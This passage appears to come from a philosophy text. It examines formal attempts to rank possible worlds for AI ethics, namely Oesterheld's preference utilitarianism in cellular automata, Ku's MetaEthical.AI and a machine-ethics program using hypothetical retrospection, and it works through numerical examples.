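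It seems strange that the agent's uncertainty about distant people could determine whether she must set out for Ben and Cy. Tarsney accepts that this is implausible at first but defends it. Beckstead and Thomas object to timid theories on similar grounds, but in their objection the amount of welfare on a distant planet changes which act is better. Here, the agent's uncertainty about that welfare changes what she is required to do. The argument also assumes we can add the value of her act to the value of the background. Leximin does not rank worlds by such a sum, so background uncertainty does not strengthen the requirement in this way for someone who uses it.

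## Has anyone specified such a ranking fully enough to compute it?

The models discussed so far start from people's welfare or preferences, or from a ranking that somebody already accepts. Two authors have tried to define a ranking from a physical description of a world, which requires working out from the physics alone who has preferences and what those preferences are. Both wanted to give an artificial intelligence a precise ethical goal, but neither reports computing a ranking of actual worlds. Researchers in machine ethics, who program computers to make moral decisions, have written smaller systems that run, but a person must first enter the values.

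### Finding preferences in a physical world

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) objects that formal utilitarians such as Harsanyi start with a list of agents who stand outside the world and act on it. Real people are made of the same material as their surroundings, and a physical description of a world does not label its agents. A complete theory must therefore determine which objects matter and what each one wants.

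Oesterheld uses a generalized version of cellular automata, which are simple model universes. A world has countably many cells, each in one of finitely many states, and a fixed rule determines the cells' states at each time step from the states of all the cells at the previous step. A *history* gives the state of every cell at every time step, so it is a complete possible world. A *structure* is any finite set of cells together with their states at one time. A person, half a person, or three cells far apart would each be a structure.

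The ranking of histories takes four steps:

1. *Treat goals as hypotheses.* A utility function u gives every history a number. For each structure s and each function u, imagine that somebody chose s in order to maximize u. Oesterheld adapts this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent.
2. *Apply Bayes' theorem.* The probability that u is the goal, given that s exists at a certain time, is P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s).
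3. *Calculate the structure's welfare.* In history h, this is Σ P(u | s) · u(h), summing over all utility functions.
4. *Add everything up.* Sum the welfare of every structure at every time step. The history with the greater total is better.

The second step is meant to avoid attributing goals to every object. Entropy, a measure of disorder, increases around almost any object, but that doesn't mean every object has disorder as a goal. If many structures serve a goal equally well, someone with that goal would be unlikely to choose any particular one, so P(s | u) is small.

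This example uses invented numbers and only three hypotheses. Goal A is simple, such as keeping one cell switched on, and goal B is more complicated. The third hypothesis is a constant utility function, which gives every history the same number and so represents having no preference. The structure in the table is very good at achieving B.

| Hypothesis | P(u) | P(s given u) | P(u given s) |
|---|---|---|---|
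| Goal A | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Goal B | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.981 |
| No preference | 0.89 | 0.0001 | 0.017 |

This structure almost certainly wants B, although B was improbable at the start. But the sum also includes random clumps of cells. Oesterheld expects these to get a high probability only for constant functions, which don't affect the ranking, but that depends on the prior, P(u). If a clump is equally likely whatever the goal, Bayes' theorem leaves the prior unchanged, so the clump has a 0.10 probability of wanting A and 0.01 of wanting B.

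One history might achieve only A and another only B, with success worth 1 and failure 0. If both contain the same structures, the structure that wants B favors the second history by about 0.98, while each clump favors the first by 0.09. Eleven clumps outweigh it, and a world of just twenty cells contains more than a million structures at every moment. The clumps would have no effect if the prior made each goal exactly as likely as its opposite, but Oesterheld does not require this. He warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison, and that it is hard to find out whether they do.

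### What Oesterheld leaves open

For the prior, Oesterheld suggests Ray Solomonoff's rule, which assigns a lower probability to a utility function the longer the computer program needed to describe it. For P(s | u), he proposes the probability that an approximately rational agent would choose s in order to maximize u. This requires a theory of rational choice, and he notes that causal and evidential decision theorists still disagree about what makes a choice rational.

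The scale of each utility function is also unspecified. The functions u and 2u represent the same preferences, but 2u counts twice as much in the sum. Oesterheld mentions limiting all utilities to the range from 0 to 1, but mostly sets the problem aside. He also adds no separate weights for different agents, but his way of counting structures has much the same effect. He counts each structure again at every time step, so an agent who lives longer counts for more. A brain with one cell left out is a separate structure that probably has nearly the same goals, so a large brain may count many times.

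Finally, the total may be infinite or depend on the order in which we add its terms. Oesterheld suggests subtracting one history's terms from the other's and checking whether the sum of the differences is positive. Like the overtaking criterion for infinite populations, this method can rank some histories with infinite totals. It leaves others unranked, and its rankings may depend on the order of the terms.

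Oesterheld calls the result "incomputable in theory and practice". No general procedure exists for calculating Solomonoff's prior, and the sums run over all structures and all possible utility functions. Applying the formula to our universe would also require translating it into real physics and knowing the state of every particle. Oesterheld presents his work as a first step that others may revise or discard.

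Oesterheld's formula counts the preferences that best explain a structure, not those it would have with better information, so a spiteful preference counts as much as a kind one. It also ranks only histories, not prospects. Its probabilities concern which preferences a structure has, not which history will occur. One could rank prospects by the expected total, but Oesterheld gives no argument for doing so. Harsanyi derived his sum of utilities from axioms about prospects, whereas Oesterheld stipulates that utilities are cardinal and should be added.

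### Ku's model of the brain

June Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, starts with adult human brains instead of arbitrary structures. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku's introduction to the project, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. Such a model specifies how each part affects the others, so one can calculate what would happen if some part were different.

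The first task is to find the *decision algorithm* that a brain implements, described in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of physical states. Ku (2019), in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, requires a function that translates brain states into states of the algorithm. We can let the brain run for a moment and then translate the result, or translate first and then run the algorithm, and both routes must always lead to the same place. Many algorithms could pass this test, so Ku looks for the one that does best on four further criteria:

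- it compresses the description of how the brain changes, which a mere list of brain states would not do;
- its degrees of belief are coherent;
- it chooses suitable means to its ends;
- it explains as much of what the brain does as possible.

The preferences must also be about something. In Ku's theory, the simplest mental states refer only to sensory states, and a brain can refer to outside things by reasoning about "the cause of this and that sensory state". A commenter on Ku's 2021 talk, *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, objects that whether a thermostat is trying to warm or cool a room depends on whether its switch controls a heater or an air conditioner, which we can't determine from the thermostat's insides alone. Ku can reply that a thermostat has no goals about the room because it does not reason about causes. The objection has less force against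 attributing goals to people, since they do reason about causes.

### Revising values by a person's own standards

Ku adjusts a person's current preferences using their higher-order standards, which they use to decide what to value and how to make decisions. The person's *rational utility function* is the one they would reach by satisfying these standards better, without changes in their values from unrelated causes.

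To find it, Ku would simulate every possible way the person's mental life could continue and combine the resulting utility functions. A continuation gets more weight if it better satisfies her standards, is more likely, and has fewer changes unrelated to those standards. Suppose she would rather stay at home than keep her promise to Ann, but thinks that preferences due to laziness should not count. In one continuation, she realizes that this preference is due to laziness and drops it. In another, she gives up a different value only because her new friends mock it. Only the second change reduces its continuation's weight, because the first follows from her own standard.

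One commenter asked how to tell a distortion from a matter of taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying a higher-order standard. This makes the account a version of the ideal-preference reading of desirability, and Ku does not have to say in advance which values are right. As in other versions, a cruel person may remain cruel. Ku accepts that probably no norms apply to all agents, but expects a great deal of overlap among humans because of their shared evolution.

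Another commenter doubted that people's basic standards settle their moral views, which also depend on the status games they play. Some people may want to protect their views from further reflection. Ku replies that status games are one of the biases the procedure filters out. This reply works if people have stable standards underneath the bias. It is less clear what the procedure should do when refusing to reflect is itself one of a person's higher-order standards.

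### Combining the results

Before comparing people, Ku replaces the terms in each person's utility function with the things in the world those terms refer to, so that everyone's function applies to the same outcomes. Ku then uses a social welfare function to find a compromise between them, which Ku compares to a "center of gravity".

The 2019 version ranks only outcomes. A commenter asked how it would rank the middle outcome against an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that this was a gap and that the utility functions would have to cover lotteries as well as outcomes. So this version does not stipulate a ranking of lotteries, let alone justify one. Adding lotteries would still leave the problem of comparing different people's utilities.

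The same commenter pointed out that the compromise depends on how finely we divide outcomes. Suppose an outcome gets one point from each person for every outcome that person ranks below it. Five people rank Keep first, Help second and Neither last, while two people rank Help first, Neither second and Keep last. Keep wins by 10 points to 9. If we then split Neither into two outcomes that differ only in the color of a passing car, which nobody cares about, Help wins by 16 points to 15. Ku's social welfare function may be different, but any measure of distance between orderings has to deal with such cases. Ku assumes for now that we already have the right division of the world into outcomes.

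### What Ku's program can do

Ku wrote the theory as a program in setlX, a language based on set theory. The program's main function takes a model of the world and a set of brain models, and is supposed to return the ethical utility function. The program is hard to test because it is written for an infinitely powerful computer. According to Ku, about 42 percent of the procedures had an automated test, but these were generally the easier procedures, and the tests used simple cases.

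Ku knows of only one part that nobody could compute even in principle, the length of the shortest program that would produce given data, and suggests approximating it. The rest should be computable, but Ku says its complexity may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". Even a toy brain with ten on-off cells has 1,024 states, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to sort those states into just two groups. A program that searched through every such translation would never finish. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, asks why moral philosophers should care how quickly the time and memory a problem requires grow with its size. Ku's program makes the theory precise enough for others to criticize, but nobody can use it to rank Keep and Help.

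### A small scheme that runs

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that makes choices under uncertainty. The program follows the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's proposal to judge an action by imagining each way it could turn out and asking whether one could still defend the choice. The programmer lists each action's possible results, their probabilities, and the utilities of whatever matters in them. The utilities belong to ordered classes, and any positive utility in a higher class counts as greater than every utility in a lower class.

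In Hansson's example, an agent can take an apple or toss a coin. If the coin lands heads, she wins a holiday in Hawaii, and otherwise she gets nothing. The holiday has a utility of 1 in the first class, and the apple has a utility of 1 in the second.

| Result | Probability | First class | Second class | Can she defend her choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the apple | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Tosses and wins | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
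| Tosses and loses | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The program compares every result of one action with every result of the other and, for each pair, finds the highest class in which they differ. The agent must defend the worse result. She succeeds if her action had a greater expected utility than the alternative in that class or any class above it. If she took the apple, she could have won the holiday instead, and she has no defense, because in the first class the apple's expected utility was 0 and the coin's was 0.5. If she tossed the coin and lost, the apple would have been better, but she can defend the toss because it had the higher expected utility in the first class. An action's score is the total probability of the results she can defend, so the coin scores 1 and the apple 0.

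The coin would still score 1 if the chance of winning were one in a million, or if the alternative were a lifetime supply of apples. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because all lexical utilities violate continuity.

However, the program's choice does not always match a lexical comparison of expected utilities. Suppose one action gives 5 in the first class for certain, and another gives an even chance of 10 or 0. The expected utilities are equal, so neither action provides a defense against the other. The certain 5 scores 0 because it is worse than a possible 10. The gamble scores 0.5 because the agent needs no defense when she wins. The program therefore chooses the gamble, and would do so even if the certain option came with an apple, because it never reaches the second class.

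Kolker and colleagues tested the program on an automated university library. The library can recommend a useful book to a student the night before a test, but only by using other students' borrowing data. If it recommends the book, there is a 60 percent chance that the student will use it. Her chance of passing is 70 percent with the book and 30 percent without. There is also a 5 percent chance that the other students will find out their data was used. The expected utilities below follow from these figures.

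| Utilities | Recommend | Do not recommend | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing +1, others find out −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing +1, others find out −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Do not recommend |
| Others find out −1 in the first class, passing +1 in the second | −0.05, then 0.54 | 0, then 0.30 | Do not recommend |

Another test gave passing a utility of 1 and added a rule against misusing data. Recommending the book always breaks the rule, so it scored 0. Not recommending it scored 0.3, the probability that the student passes anyway, because if she failed, the library could not defend that result on utilitarian grounds.

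These calculations are easy because people have already worked out what could happen, how likely it is and how much it matters, and because the program uses a few true-or-false features instead of whole worlds. The program makes no assumption about what desirability is, so the values a programmer enters can reflect preferences, welfare or duties.

Its ranking of prospects is stipulated. Kolker and colleagues defend utility classes with Hansson's observation that apples and holidays are not proportionally comparable, since an offer of 1,001 apples may be no more attractive than an offer of 1,000. But being unable to say how many apples a holiday is worth does not imply that any chance of a holiday is worth more than any number of apples. A range of possible exchange rates, as with the apples and oranges in the last section, would represent our uncertainty better.
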